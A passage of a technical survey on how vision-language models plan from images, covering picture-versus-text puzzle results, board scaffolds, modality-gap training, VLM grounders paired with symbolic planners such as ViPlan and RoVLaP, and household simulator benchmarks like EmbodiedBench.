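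OpenAI's o4-mini solved 12.6% of the 500 test puzzles from text and 5.6% from screenshots. Later papers from the same group often compare the 5.6% with 15.8%, but o4-mini reached 15.8% only when the prompt also contained a worked example, so 12.6% is the fairer comparison. By either comparison, it solved less than half as many puzzles from screenshots as from text. Planning was hard for it even in text. With the worked example, it solved 47.7% of the easiest puzzles but only one of the 89 hardest.

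Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!*, turned these puzzles into a step-by-step game called Spatial-Gym that offers only legal moves. Qwen3-VL-32B, an open-weight VLM, solved 10.2% from text alone. Its score dropped to 2.8% when a picture of the board was added to the text, close to the 2.4% that a program moving at random solves. Qwen3-32B, a text-only model from the same family, scored 10.6%, so having a vision component did not in itself weaken the model.

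This result is odd because the text still contained every fact the model needed. A model that got nothing from the picture should have stayed at about 10%. The picture seems to have interfered with the model's use of the text, and Kaesberg and colleagues report that the model had particular trouble indexing the grid. They tested only one model family, so the effect may not be general.

### Drawing the same board six ways

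*Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, August 2026), from the same group, keeps the SPaRC puzzles as pictures but changes how they are drawn. The changes, called scaffolds, begin with letters marking the start and end, then add row and column numbers along the border, then coordinates inside the board, and finally replace the symbols with words such as "star". The layout, rules and solutions stay the same. The group tested seven open-weight models on the 500 puzzles, and the table gives the percentage that each of the four strongest solved.

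| Version of the board | Qwen 3.5 397B | Qwen 3.5 27B | Gemma 4 31B | GLM 4.6V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 14.4 | 8.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Start and end markers | 32.6 | 23.0 | 9.2 | 2.6 |
| Row and column numbers | 16.8 | 12.0 | 9.8 | 1.2 |
| Numbers and markers together | 45.8 | 35.0 | 22.4 | 7.6 |
| Coordinates printed in the cells | 47.8 | 40.0 | 25.0 | 12.8 |
| Coordinates, with words for symbols | 48.4 | 37.6 | 26.2 | 10.6 |
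| Text only, no picture | 38.0 | 33.9 | 16.6 | 8.4 |

For Qwen 3.5 397B, the markers alone added 18 points and the numbers alone added 2, but together they added 31. This makes sense because the answer is a list of coordinates, so a model has to find both where the line starts and the coordinates of that point. The numbering counts the lines as well as the cells between them, so a board three cells wide has seven columns of coordinates, which a model given only the plain picture has to infer. Once the endpoints and numbering were clear, printing more coordinates and spelling out the symbols added less than 3 points.

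The other three models never solved more than 4% of the puzzles in any version, including text, so scaffolds could not make up for their inability to do the puzzles.

The errors are consistent with this account. Averaged over the seven models, 11.8% of paths joined the right endpoints on the original board, compared with about 90% when the cells contained coordinates. In a separate test, the models had to transcribe the board without solving it. Qwen 3.5 397B identified the start point 69% of the time, the end point 48% and a gap in the line 21%, and it usually mistook gaps for ordinary path. With coordinates and words on the board, it identified all three every time.

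Average accuracy per symbol doesn't show how much damage such errors do. Qwen 3.5 397B got 87.3% of the rule symbols right on the original board, but if its errors were independent, it would read ten symbols without a mistake only about a quarter of the time. The share of boards that a model transcribed without error correlated very strongly with the share that it solved (r = 0.96), while its average accuracy per symbol correlated much less (r = 0.51). More capable models do better at both tasks, so the correlation does not prove that accurate transcription caused models to solve more boards.

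Kaesberg and colleagues also checked whether any change to the picture would have helped. Grid lines without numbers raised the scores of the three strongest models by 0.2 to 2.6 points. An empty margin where the numbers would have gone lowered all three scores, and Qwen 3.5 397B fell from 14.4% to 4.4%. The models seem to have counted the margin as part of the board, because their endpoints were often off by exactly one position. Printing the numbers in the margin removed most of these errors.

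Poor image quality mattered less than poor labelling. With coordinates on the board, washed-out colours and lower resolution changed the scores of the two models tested by less than 4 points. Rotating the whole board lowered Qwen 3.5 397B's score by 9 points and Gemma 4 31B's by about 4.

Even when the puzzles were given as coordinates and words, every model's accuracy fell as they got harder. It dropped sharply at the two highest of the five difficulty levels, where the strong models were no longer far ahead of the weak ones. The best model could read these boards almost perfectly, so most of its errors on them were probably planning errors.

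### A limit of vision or a bad drawing

Many researchers thought VLMs did worse on puzzles given as pictures than as text because they get less usable information from images than from words, however the puzzle is drawn. Another possible explanation is that the tests chose a poor way to draw the puzzles, and that a better drawing of the same puzzle would close the gap.

The scaffold study rules out the strong version of the first reading, because text was not an upper limit on what Qwen 3.5 397B could do. The model scored 10.4 points higher with its best picture than with text (95% interval 6.2 to 14.6 points). Words in the picture do not explain this, since the model scored 47.8% with coordinates and the ordinary symbols. A text score is therefore a poor measure of a model's "true" planning ability.

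The results still support a weaker claim, that the models could not tell where things were without help. The scaffolds work by printing letters and numbers on the image, which VLMs read well. People solved 98% of the puzzles from the same unlabelled drawings, so the drawings were clear enough to use. Kaesberg and colleagues say the gains are partly built in, because they designed each scaffold around what the puzzle demands, and they do not claim that the method carries over to robots. A kitchen has no grid to number, and a program would have to find the objects before it could label them.

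Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in another game, Sokoban. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small open-weight model, for the row and column of a marked cell on the board. It was right 83.3% of the time when the board was given as text, 23.3% when it was given as a picture, and 75.4% when the picture had numbers along its border. Since models also miscount identical squares in text, the weakness seems to be in indexing positions, and to show up more often with pictures because they seldom label every position.

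### Frontier models in 2026

The scaffold study covered only open-weight models. Zhang and colleagues also tested two closed models, using 225 newly generated Sokoban levels with one to three boxes, and a maze game with the same graphics but no boxes. Each board had a picture version and a text-grid version, and the two prompts differed only in the sentence that described the format. The model either wrote its whole plan at once or played up to three moves at a time and then saw the updated board. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

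| Model and setting | Sokoban, picture | Sokoban, text | Maze, picture | Maze, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1, whole plan | 61.8 | 66.2 | 89.3 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, whole plan | 82.2 | 80.0 | 97.8 | 98.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, whole plan | 1.3 | 8.9 | 13.8 | 48.9 |
| GPT-6.1, a few moves at a time | 81.3 | 85.3 | 99.6 | 96.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, a few moves at a time | 87.1 | 84.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
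| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a few moves at a time | 5.8 | 32.4 | 46.7 | 84.4 |

The two closed models now do about as well from pictures as from text. With pictures, GPT-6.1 scored about 4 points lower in Sokoban and 3 to 7 points higher in the maze, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored slightly higher in Sokoban. Both models plan well enough that a serious problem reading the pictures would have lowered their scores. GPT-6.1 still located cells less accurately in plain pictures (89.7%) than in text (99.2%), but this had little effect on its play.

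The small open model's results show how weak planning can hide trouble reading pictures. When it had to write the whole plan, it scored 7.6 points lower from pictures than from text in Sokoban, and 35.1 points lower in the easier maze. (The paper's abstract gives the rise as 7.6 to 37.7, but the second figure is for step-by-step play.) The other four open models solved almost no Sokoban levels from pictures, but most of them did no better from text. Three of them applied the rules with 89% to 98% accuracy when told what the next two cells contained, but could not apply them to a board.

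Other results from pictures alone support the same conclusion. *Learning Visual Spatial Planning from Symbolic State via Modality-Gap-Aware Self-Distillation* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on mazes with holes like those in VSP. On 8×8 grids, GPT-4o solved 13%, GPT-5 32% and Gemini 3 Flash 97%. For comparison, *ViDecide* (2026), a study of video-generating models, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the opening picture of each of 50 puzzles per game and asked for the moves in words. Claude solved almost all of them.

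Success on flat boards does not carry over to every visual task. Luo and colleagues also used mazes with walls, where Gemini 3 Flash solved 75.6% of the smallest and 16.4% of the largest. In *Planning with the Views* (2026), models had to plan a series of viewpoint changes to reach a target view. The best of 13 VLMs, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 21.3%, although the models could usually follow a single change. GPT-5.4 Pro beat GPT-5.4 on every task, which suggests that more computation when answering helps. The low scores could be due to either misreading or bad planning.

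More reasoning does not make up for a model's inability to read the board. Qwen 3.5 27B wrote 31,000 to 50,000 tokens per puzzle on the original SPaRC pictures but solved only 8.2% of the puzzles.

### Training models to close the gap

If a model plans badly because it misreads pictures, training it to read them should improve its plans. Zhang and colleagues trained only the vision component of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, using questions about what was where on a board. Its accuracy in locating cells rose from 23.3% to 90.8%, and its step-by-step Sokoban score rose from 5.8% to 20.4%. On the maze game, which was not in the training data, whole-plan success rose from 13.8% to 67.1%, compared with 48.9% from text before training. The same training did not help a model that could not apply the rules, and neither did training on a solver's solutions. This is the best evidence that misreading pictures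 limited this particular model's planning.

Luo and colleagues tried to teach reading and planning together, in a method they call MGSD. In the first stage the model learns to report the state of a puzzle from its picture, such as the coordinates of the player and the holes. The second stage is self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself. The student sees only the picture and writes out its reasoning. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, sees the exact state in symbols and a correct plan. At each word of the student's answer, training moves the student's probabilities for the next word towards the teacher's, by minimising

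L = Σₜ D_KL(student's probabilities at *t* ‖ teacher's probabilities at *t*)

where D_KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The symbols disappear after training, and the finished model works from pictures alone.

Training raised the average success of a 4-billion-parameter model playing three games from pictures from 11.2% to 30.5%, and that of an 8-billion-parameter model from 17.2% to 35.6%. Before training, the same models scored 36.9% and 43.1% when they received the state in symbols. Luo and colleagues call those scores upper bounds, but on 5×5 grids with holes, the smaller model solved 60% from pictures after training, compared with 51% from symbols before training.

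The first stage alone raised the smaller model's reading score from 29.2% to 43.1%, but the share of puzzles it solved when given the correct state fell from 35.2% to 24.3%. Zhang and colleagues left the language part of their model unchanged, which may be why they did not run into this problem. The second stage restored the lost planning ability. The teacher needed the symbols for this training to work, since a teacher given only the picture and the correct plan left the model at its original 11.2%.

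Kaesberg and colleagues found that how a puzzle is drawn also affects what a model can learn. They trained two small Qwen models by reinforcement learning, rewarding valid paths. On the original pictures, neither model improved measurably, and both stayed below 2%. With coordinates and words on the board, the same training raised one model's score from 1.4% to 5.2% and the other's from 1.2% to 5.8%.

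Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Planning*, used a model that works without language. Trained only on images and video, it answers with a series of pictures, each showing the board after one more move, and a program works out the moves from the changes between them. During reinforcement learning, the model received +1 for a move that brought the goal closer, 0 for a legal move that did not, and −5 for an illegal one. Averaged over three games, it produced a shortest plan for 80.6% of puzzles, compared with 53.6% for a fine-tuned VLM that answered in words.

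Xu and colleagues attribute the text-answering models' lower scores to errors in putting the picture into words. When these models first wrote out the layout, about a quarter of the descriptions were wrong. But the comparison also involves two different base models, and most of the image-only model's advantage came from reinforcement learning. With ordinary supervised training it scored 56.1%, barely above the text-answering one. Reinforcement learning did not help the text-answering models, which Xu and colleagues attribute to their misreadings. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 answered in words, and their later results make it hard to argue that language is the wrong medium for such puzzles.

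Training with images might also help a model on tests given only in text. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, trained pairs of models from scratch on the same text in the same order. One model in each pair also received the images that went with the text, and the other received meaningless padding of the same length. Both then took text-only tests. At the largest model size, the model trained with images solved 27.6% of Blocksworld problems and the one trained with padding solved 21.0%. On problems with 5 to 12 blocks, the figures were 16.6% and 13.0%. Scores on general language tests were about the same.

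The image-trained model averaged higher on spatial tests at five of the six sizes, but each comparison uses only one pair of training runs, so some of the difference may be chance. The padding model more often wrote a legal plan that stopped short of the goal (1,121 cases against 523), while the image-trained model more often attempted an illegal action (882 against 427). Many of these illegal actions were attempts to pick up a covered block. The model would put A on B too early and then be unable to move B onto C, the same ordering mistake that early planners made on Sussman's three-block problem.

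## Letting the model read the scene and a symbolic planner make the plan

A symbolic planner never puts actions in the wrong order if its description of the scene is correct. One remedy for VLMs that plan badly is therefore to have them describe the scene and let a symbolic planner order the actions. Studies comparing this arrangement with direct planning by the VLM on the same tasks have found conflicting results. Which works better depends on the domain, the model, and how much the model may write before it answers.

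### ViPlan's loop

ViPlan, the benchmark by Merler and colleagues, compares the two arrangements under matched conditions. When the VLM works as a grounder, the system goes through these steps:

1. The VLM looks at the first image and answers a question about every possible predicate.
2. Fast Downward makes a plan from the answers.
3. Before each action, the VLM answers questions about that action's preconditions.
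4. If they all hold, the simulator carries out the action.
5. The VLM looks at the new image and answers questions about the action's effects.
6. If an answer differs from what the rules predict, the system goes back to step 1 with the current image. Otherwise it moves on to the next action.

It rereads the whole scene in step 6 because a failed action may have changed something its rules do not cover. For example, the robot may have knocked over one bowl while moving another.

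Direct planning also runs in a closed loop. With each new image, the model receives the goal, the rules of each action in English, and a record of earlier actions that shows which ones failed. Each arrangement has four variants, for eight methods in total. The direct planner writes either a whole plan or only the next action, with or without written reasoning. The grounder also runs with or without written reasoning, and with or without a reminder of the answers that led to its last mistake.

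Each of the two domains has 75 tasks, 25 at each of three levels of difficulty. The Blocksworld tasks have three to six coloured blocks and need 3 to 15 moves. In the household tasks, set in the iGibson 2.0 simulator, a one-armed robot sorts books, closes windows or cleans out drawers in 4 to 15 actions. Merler and colleagues first screened 21 open models on the benchmark's own tasks, then ran all eight methods on the best five, which have 27 to 78 billion parameters.

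### Opposite results in two domains

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the five models and the four variants of each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Blocksworld, simple | Blocksworld, medium | Blocksworld, hard | Household, simple | Household, medium | Household, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct planning | 22 | 6 | 1 | 58 | 27 | 18 |
| Grounder | 67 | 47 | 24 | 11 | 1 | 3 |

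Overall, grounders solved 46% of the Blocksworld tasks and direct planners 9%. In the household tasks, grounders solved 5% and direct planners 34%. Merler and colleagues explain the reversal by noting that stacking blocks requires exact tracking of positions, which general knowledge doesn't help with, while household chores follow routines that appear often in a language model's training text.

The models included in the Blocksworld average performed very differently. With the plain grounding method, InternVL3.5 38B solved 83% of the tasks, while Gemma-3 27B solved 7%, compared with 9% when it planned directly. InternVL3.5 answered 98% to 100% of the questions about the blocks correctly, and Gemma 93% to 96%. Handing the planning to a program therefore helped only models that read the blocks almost perfectly.

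The household result contradicts the earlier DKPROMPT study, in which the symbolic planner did better but the direct planner could not replan. That study used only closed models and five tasks in OmniGibson, a newer household simulator. Its tasks and code are not public, so it is hard to check how much of the difference replanning explains.

### Planning with a blank image

To find out how much the models relied on the picture, Merler and colleagues replaced every image with a blank one and left the text unchanged. They tested only InternVL3.5 38B this way. When it planned directly, its success rate fell from 16% to 4% in Blocksworld and stayed at 24% in the household tasks. When it worked as a grounder, its success rate fell to zero in both domains.

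The household prompt would help even a model that cannot see a lot. It states the goal, explains each action, gives information about objects out of view and reports which actions have failed. A model told to put a book on a shelf can guess the usual sequence (go to the book, grasp it, go to the shelf, put it down) and correct itself when an action fails. Direct-planning scores on these tasks are therefore weak evidence that a model has interpreted the scene.

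The picture may still have mattered for longer tasks. With a blank image, the model solved 16 of the 25 simple tasks, compared with 11 with the real image, but none of the 25 hard ones, compared with 5. The average over all 50 tasks was therefore the same. Merler and colleagues ran each task only once, so both changes could be partly due to chance.

### Which facts the models misread

In Blocksworld, the stronger models were almost always right about which block was on which and which column was to the left. They did worse on whether a block was clear, where some of the 21 screened models were close to chance. Whether a block is clear follows from what is on what, so a program could work it out without querying the model.

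The Blocksworld accuracy figures also slightly overstate the models' ability. The system asks about the left-to-right order of the columns, although no action in ViPlan depends on it. Excluding questions that pair an object with itself, five blocks and five columns give 90 possible questions, 40 of which concern column order. Most models answered these easy questions perfectly.

Accuracy was much lower in the household tasks. Even the strongest models answered fewer than 90% of the questions correctly on whether something was open, within the robot's reach or next to something else. InternVL3.5 38B, the most accurate model on the blocks questions, answered only 46% to 55% of all household questions correctly. Merler and colleagues blame partial observability for the grounders' poor results, but that can't fully explain them, because the researchers asked only about things in view and took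 the rest from the simulator's records. The wording of the questions probably matters as much. A photograph shows which block is on top, but whether two objects are "next to" each other depends on how close they must be to count.

### Written reasoning

Asking the models to reason in writing before answering did not consistently help. It barely changed the grounders' scores, and it lowered success on household tasks from 39% to 23% for direct planners that wrote whole plans. Some models got stuck, and one repeated the same paragraph 24 times until it ran out of tokens.

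Answers were limited to 1,024 tokens. Of the five models, only Qwen3-VL 32B reached the limit, so Merler and colleagues reran it on the household tasks with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Its success rate rose from 20% to 35%, which raised the five-model average to 26%, still well below the 39% without written reasoning.

Written reasoning did bring large gains in Blocksworld, though, which are lost in the averages. With it, Qwen3-VL 32B went from 4% to 48% on the simple tasks when planning directly. GPT-4.1, which Merler and colleagues ran for comparison, went from 24% to 84% on the simple tasks and from 4% to 48% on the medium ones. Both models did worse with written reasoning on the household tasks. Overall, written reasoning helped some of the better models when the order of actions was the hard part, but hurt performance when a familiar routine was enough.

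### How one misread fact spreads

In the earlier problem, C is on A, B is beside them, and the goal is A on B and B on C. If the VLM misreads C as lying on the table, the planner's input describes all three blocks as clear, and the planner returns a four-action plan: pick-up(B), stack(B,C), pick-up(A), stack(A,B). B and C are in fact clear, so the first two actions succeed and pass every check. The third, pick-up(A), fails because C is still on A, and B is now on C. Reaching the goal from there takes eight more actions, compared with six from the start.

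If the VLM now reports that A is covered, the system can recover by rereading the scene and making a new plan. If the VLM still reports that A is clear, the simulator rejects the action and the image stays the same. Merler and colleagues ran the models at a setting that makes them give the same answer to the same question, so the mistake tends to repeat.

This happened in two ways. When a model wrongly answered that a precondition was not met, the planner could no longer find a plan. In one case, the model answered that an orange block was not at the top of its column. When a model wrongly answered that a precondition was met, the robot tried the same illegal action over and over, such as opening a window that was already open. Reminding the model of its earlier answers made almost no difference. Grounders solved 47% in Blocksworld with or without the reminder, and 5% in the household tasks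 with it instead of 4%.

This problem gets worse as the number of questions grows. If a model answers each question correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets all *n* answers right with probability *pⁿ*. The three-block problem above needs 16 answers to describe the starting state. A ViPlan task can require up to 120.

| Accuracy per question | All 16 correct | All 120 correct |
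|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 89% |
| 99% | 85% | 30% |
| 98% | 72% | 9% |
| 95% | 44% | 0.2% |

A model that answers 99% of single questions about images correctly would pass most tests of visual understanding, but it would answer 120 questions in a row without a mistake only 30% of the time.

The real results are better than this arithmetic suggests. InternVL3.5 38B answered about 98% of the questions correctly on the hard Blocksworld tasks and solved 60% of the tasks. Errors tend to occur together, since a model that mistakenly sees C on the table will probably also call A clear. Some errors concern facts that the plan never uses, and the checks before and after each action catch others. Success still falls very steeply as accuracy drops. Gemma-3 27B answered 93% of the questions correctly on the medium tasks but solved none of the tasks.

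Random action failures hurt the loop much less than errors in reading the scene do. In an earlier version of the Blocksworld test, Merler and colleagues made one action in ten fail at random. InternVL3.5 38B still solved 100% of the simple tasks, 88% of the medium ones and 68% of the hard ones, about the same as when every action worked.

### Formalizing photographs of real blocks

He and colleagues built BLOCKSWORLD-REAL, a set of 102 Blocksworld problems made with real blocks in a robotics laboratory, and used it to test VLMs as formalizers, which write the whole PDDL problem file. A camera on a robot's arm swept around each arrangement, and the researchers kept four of its hundred frames. The pictures have blur, odd colours and cluttered backgrounds, and blocks often hide one another. The plans average 12 steps.

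Their second new set, ALFRED-MULTI, has 150 problems from a simulated household, with an average of four to six images each. The chores include microwaving food and moving a clock to a desk. They selected images that show at least one object the correct plan needs, so the model never has to search the house. They also used an existing set of ten simulated Blocksworld problems.

They gave all three sets to GPT-5.2 and to Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open-weight model, and had each model produce the file in five ways. In three of them, the model wrote the file at once, after describing the scene, or after listing the objects and their relations. In the other two, a program listed every possible predicate and the model judged them all in one call or each in a separate call. All five methods beat direct planning on all three sets with both models. Judging each predicate separately, as a grounder does,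 helped least, possibly because answers given in isolation can contradict one another, whereas a model that writes the whole file can keep its facts consistent.

Every PDDL file compiled, so the errors were in the content, not the syntax. He and colleagues measured these errors with precision, the share of the facts in the model's file that are true, and recall, the share of the true facts that the file includes. Recall was consistently lower, so the models left out true facts more often than they included false ones.

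The planner treats missing facts as false, so leaving out a true fact does as much harm as adding a false one. The models often recorded that a block was on the table or that it was clear, but not both, so the planner's rules did not allow the robot to lift it.

In the three-block example, a file with the invented fact clear(A) leads the planner to an illegal plan. He et al. are therefore too optimistic when they suggest that a file with high recall and low precision would still give a plan, only a less efficient one.

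Qwen3-VL-235B described the starting state much less accurately than it wrote the goal, which it took from the text. GPT-5.2 did about equally well on both, so reading the blocks was no longer its main problem, although both models still had trouble with the multi-view sets. Writing a description first helped Qwen but did little for GPT-5.2. It raised success by 0% to 24%, depending on the model, and used many more tokens.

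### Do these results show that VLMs cannot plan?

The title of the study by He and colleagues says that VLMs "cannot plan". Their direct planners did badly on all three sets, but the models had one attempt with no feedback and could write at most 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words) per answer.

The 1,024-token limit restricts a direct planner much more than a formalizer. He and colleagues chose it so that the problem file would not be cut off, and a formalizer needs little more space than that file takes up. Fast Downward then searches for a plan without using any of those tokens. A direct planner has to read four photographs, work out a 12-step plan and write it down within the same limit. When Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the classical planners on puzzles in text, it could write up to 65,536 tokens, 64 times as many.

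He and colleagues partly concede this, attributing the weak direct planning to a lack of the long reasoning that text models use on hard problems. If that is right, their result reflects how they ran the models more than what VLMs can do. They also used the "Instruct" version of their Qwen model, which does not reason at length before answering.

A higher token limit might not have closed the gap. Some models write tens of thousands of tokens about a picture puzzle and still fail because they cannot read the board. The study supports the narrower conclusion that a VLM limited to short answers and a single attempt plans far better with a symbolic planner than without one. This is still useful to know because many robots need quick answers.

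### A newer model reverses ViPlan's pattern

If the limits on direct planning come partly from the model and its settings, ViPlan's results should change with a different model. In *SYMBOLIZER*, Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum (2026) reran ViPlan with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small, cheap closed model, and compared ViPlan's two arrangements with their own system. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

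| Method, with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Blocksworld, simple | Blocksworld, medium | Blocksworld, hard | Household, simple | Household, medium | Household, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct planning | 96 | 92 | 44 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Grounder | 80 | 20 | 0 | 44 | 48 | 0 |
| SYMBOLIZER | 100 | 100 | 76 | 92 | 88 | 40 |

Direct planning now does better in Blocksworld and the grounder does better in the household tasks, the opposite of what Merler and colleagues found. The Blocksworld result is easy to believe, since written reasoning had already brought GPT-4.1 to 84% on the simple tasks. It is also evidence that VLMs don't need a symbolic planner to stack blocks.

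The household results are harder to explain. Azirar and colleagues attribute their lower scores to using a cheap model. But Gemma-3 12B, a small open model, solved 64% of the simple household tasks by direct planning in the original study, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite solved 8% in the rerun. The gap could come from a fault in the rerun, such as answers in a format that the program could not read, or from a real weakness of the model. Given both studies, it is unsafe to say that either arrangement suits either domain.

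SYMBOLIZER changes both parts of the grounder's work. The VLM first lists the objects, each with a type. It then writes down the predicates that hold, instead of answering a separate question about every possible one. The software lets it fill each slot only with a listed object of the right type. The model can still misread the scene, but it cannot misspell a name, or state that a table is on a cup if the predicate's types rule that out. Up to ten worked examples show it how to use each predicate.

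The second change is that SYMBOLIZER needs no rules for the actions. It finds out what an action would do by running it in a simulator. Its search favours states with fewer unmet parts of the goal and breaks ties in favour of states with new combinations of facts. In six test domains, this search solved 60% to 100% of problems, while direct planning with the same model solved 12% to 44%. Letting the VLM guide the search as well made a difference in only one domain.

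The reading step also worked on photographs of real blocks, where both Gemini models that Azirar and colleagues tested identified every predicate correctly. Kitchen scenes with smaller objects were harder. The best model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.85 there, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's was 0.70.

SYMBOLIZER's improvement, to 92% and 88% in the ViPlan household tasks, may come partly from easier input. Azirar and colleagues describe those tasks as giving the starting state in words instead of pictures, whereas Merler and colleagues' grounder answered questions about images. SYMBOLIZER also needs a simulator that can predict the result of any action, and somebody would have to build one before the system could work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

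### Planning for several possible scenes

All the systems described so far commit to a single reading of the scene. RoVLaP, the system in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026), keeps several readings and looks for a plan that works for all of them.

RoVLaP asks the VLM about each predicate and lets it answer "true", "false" or "null", where "null" means that the image doesn't show enough to tell. The system does not record only the answer. It takes the probabilities that the model assigns to the words and computes

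*p* = P(true) / (P(true) + P(false))

If "null" is the likeliest word, it sets *p* to 0.5. It then combines each new reading with its earlier belief *β* by adding log-odds:

logit(*β*) ← logit(*β*) + logit(*p*), where logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

Starting from 0.5, two readings of 0.8 raise the belief to 0.94, and a "null" leaves it where it was.

The system multiplies these beliefs to estimate how likely each complete state is, and rules out impossible combinations, such as the robot holding two things at once. It collects the most likely states until their probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. A conformant planner, a type of symbolic planner, then searches for one plan that reaches the goal from every collected state.

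For example, suppose that in ViPlan's one-action version of Blocksworld, the system can't tell whether C is on A or on the table in column 3, and column 4 is empty. Moving C, then B, then A to column 4 builds the right tower in both cases. If C was already on the table, the plan wastes only one move.

Azran and colleagues tested RoVLaP on ViPlan's household tasks with GPT-4.1. They removed the information Merler and colleagues had supplied about hidden objects, so the robot no longer knew that a missing bowl was in a cabinet.

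| Method, with GPT-4.1 | Simple | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct planning | 20.0% | 7.1% | 33.3% |
| Grounder | 40.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% |
| RoVLaP | 86.7% | 57.1% | 66.7% |

RoVLaP also called its planner less often, about twice per task, while the grounder needed four to ten calls. When the bowl might be in the cabinet, RoVLaP opened the cabinet first, a plan that works whether or not the bowl is inside. The direct planner tried to grasp the bowl through the closed door.

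When planning directly, GPT-4.1 solved 88% of the simple household tasks with the hidden-object information and 20% without it. This comparison with ViPlan is rough because the two studies differ in other ways too, but it suggests that much of direct planning's success in the household tasks came from facts the simulator supplied in words.

These percentages are consistent with 15 simple, 14 medium and 9 hard trials, so different results on a few tasks would change them a lot. RoVLaP's first plan was valid more often than the grounder's only on the simple tasks (67% against 40%). On the medium and hard tasks the two were equal, so RoVLaP's advantage there must have come from updating its beliefs and replanning.

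Azran and colleagues prove that the true state will be in RoVLaP's collection if the errors in its beliefs, summed over all predicates, stay below the threshold. This condition is demanding, since with 90 predicates and a threshold of 0.9, the average error per predicate must be under 0.01. They also prove that repeated looks will eventually bring the true state into the collection, provided that the VLM always favours the right answer about whatever it can see. ViPlan's failures suggest that this assumption often does not hold. If a model keeps mistaking an open window for a closed one, combining its readings makes the system more certain of the mistake.

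### Who writes the rules

Most of these systems rely on an expert to supply the predicates and the rules for every action. Merler and colleagues spent months adapting their household simulator, which included writing those rules and programming each predicate. A robot that encounters a new kind of appliance would need more rules and predicates.

Several groups are trying to automate this. Merler and colleagues mention work that uses VLMs to propose predicates from images, and work in which a robot learns predicates and actions by trial and error. Learned predicates could also help with the ambiguous questions in ViPlan, because if the VLM cannot judge a predicate like "next to" reliably, a system could replace it with one that the VLM can.

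VLMFP uses two VLMs to generate the action rules as well as the problem file. One model writes the PDDL, and the other predicts the results of particular robot actions. The first model revises its files when they don't match the predictions.

An error in a generated rule spoils every plan that uses the action, rather than just one plan as a misread scene does. A validator such as VAL would not detect the error, since it checks plans against the same rules. Unless a person reviews the rules, the error appears only when the robot or a simulator tries the action.

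## Household tasks in simulators, with and without images

In a household simulator, a model can carry out a chore from the first instruction to the finished result. Each action changes the simulated house, a virtual camera shows the model the new state, and a program checks at the end whether the goal has been met. There is reason to doubt that a high score shows the model can both see and plan, since one model solved as many of ViPlan's household tasks with blank images as with real ones. Larger benchmarks show how widely that doubt applies.

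### One episode

One task in *EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is "Put washed lettuce in the refrigerator". The model receives this instruction, a picture from the robot's camera, ten worked examples, an English description of the rules for each type of skill, and a numbered list of 171 to 298 permitted skills, such as "find an apple".

The model describes the picture, reviews its earlier actions, reasons about what to do next and writes a plan in words. It then turns the plan into skill numbers. A good plan for the lettuce would be to find it, pick it up, find the sink, put the lettuce down, turn the tap on and off, pick the lettuce up again, find the fridge, open it, put the lettuce in and close the door.

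The simulator carries out the skills in order. If one is impossible, for example because the robot is already holding something, the simulator returns a message with the reason, and the model makes a new plan from the latest image. The episode ends when the goal is met, after 30 actions, or after more than ten invalid ones. It also ends if the model wrongly treats the task as finished and returns an empty plan.

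GPT-4o planned in a closed loop on these household tasks, but it averaged only 4.4 rounds of planning for 16.3 actions per episode. It therefore chose most of its actions without seeing the result of the one before.

### Four environments and 19 models

EmbodiedBench has 1,128 tasks in four environments, two of which use high-level actions and have 300 tasks each. In one, EB-ALFRED, which contains the lettuce task, the "find" skill takes the robot to any object. In the other, EB-Habitat, the robot can go only to furniture, so it may have to visit several places before it sees what it needs.

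The other two environments use low-level actions. In EB-Navigation's 300 tasks, the model has to get close to a named object by moving 25 centimetres at a time, turning 90 degrees or tilting the camera. In EB-Manipulation's 228 tasks, it controls an arm by writing seven numbers for the gripper's position, its angle and whether it is open. To make this easier, the prompt gives the coordinates of every visible object, and the image has a numbered box around each one.

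Yang and colleagues tested 19 models. The table gives the percentage of tasks that seven of them completed.

| Model | EB-ALFRED | EB-Habitat | EB-Navigation | EB-Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 59.0 | 57.7 | 28.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0 | 68.0 | 44.7 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.3 | 56.3 | 24.3 | 21.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52.3 | 42.3 | 48.7 | 16.7 |
| InternVL2.5-78B-MPO | 40.0 | 52.3 | 47.0 | 21.9 |
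| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 39.7 | 37.7 | 45.0 | 16.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.7 | 14.3 | 25.7 | 9.6 |

They conclude that models do well on high-level tasks and struggle with low-level ones. This holds for manipulation, where no model reached 30%, but less well for navigation. GPT-4o did about as well on navigation as on the household sets, and both Qwen models did better on navigation than on either household set.

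Each household set has six groups of 50 tasks. One group has plain instructions, and another needs long plans. In the others, the instructions may refer to the fridge as something that keeps food fresh, bury the request in chatter, or identify objects by colour, shape or position. Yang and colleagues call the long tasks the hardest, which is true for most of the smaller models. But in EB-Habitat, the three strongest closed models did worst on instructions that identify objects by position, scoring 36% to 38%.

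### What newer models score

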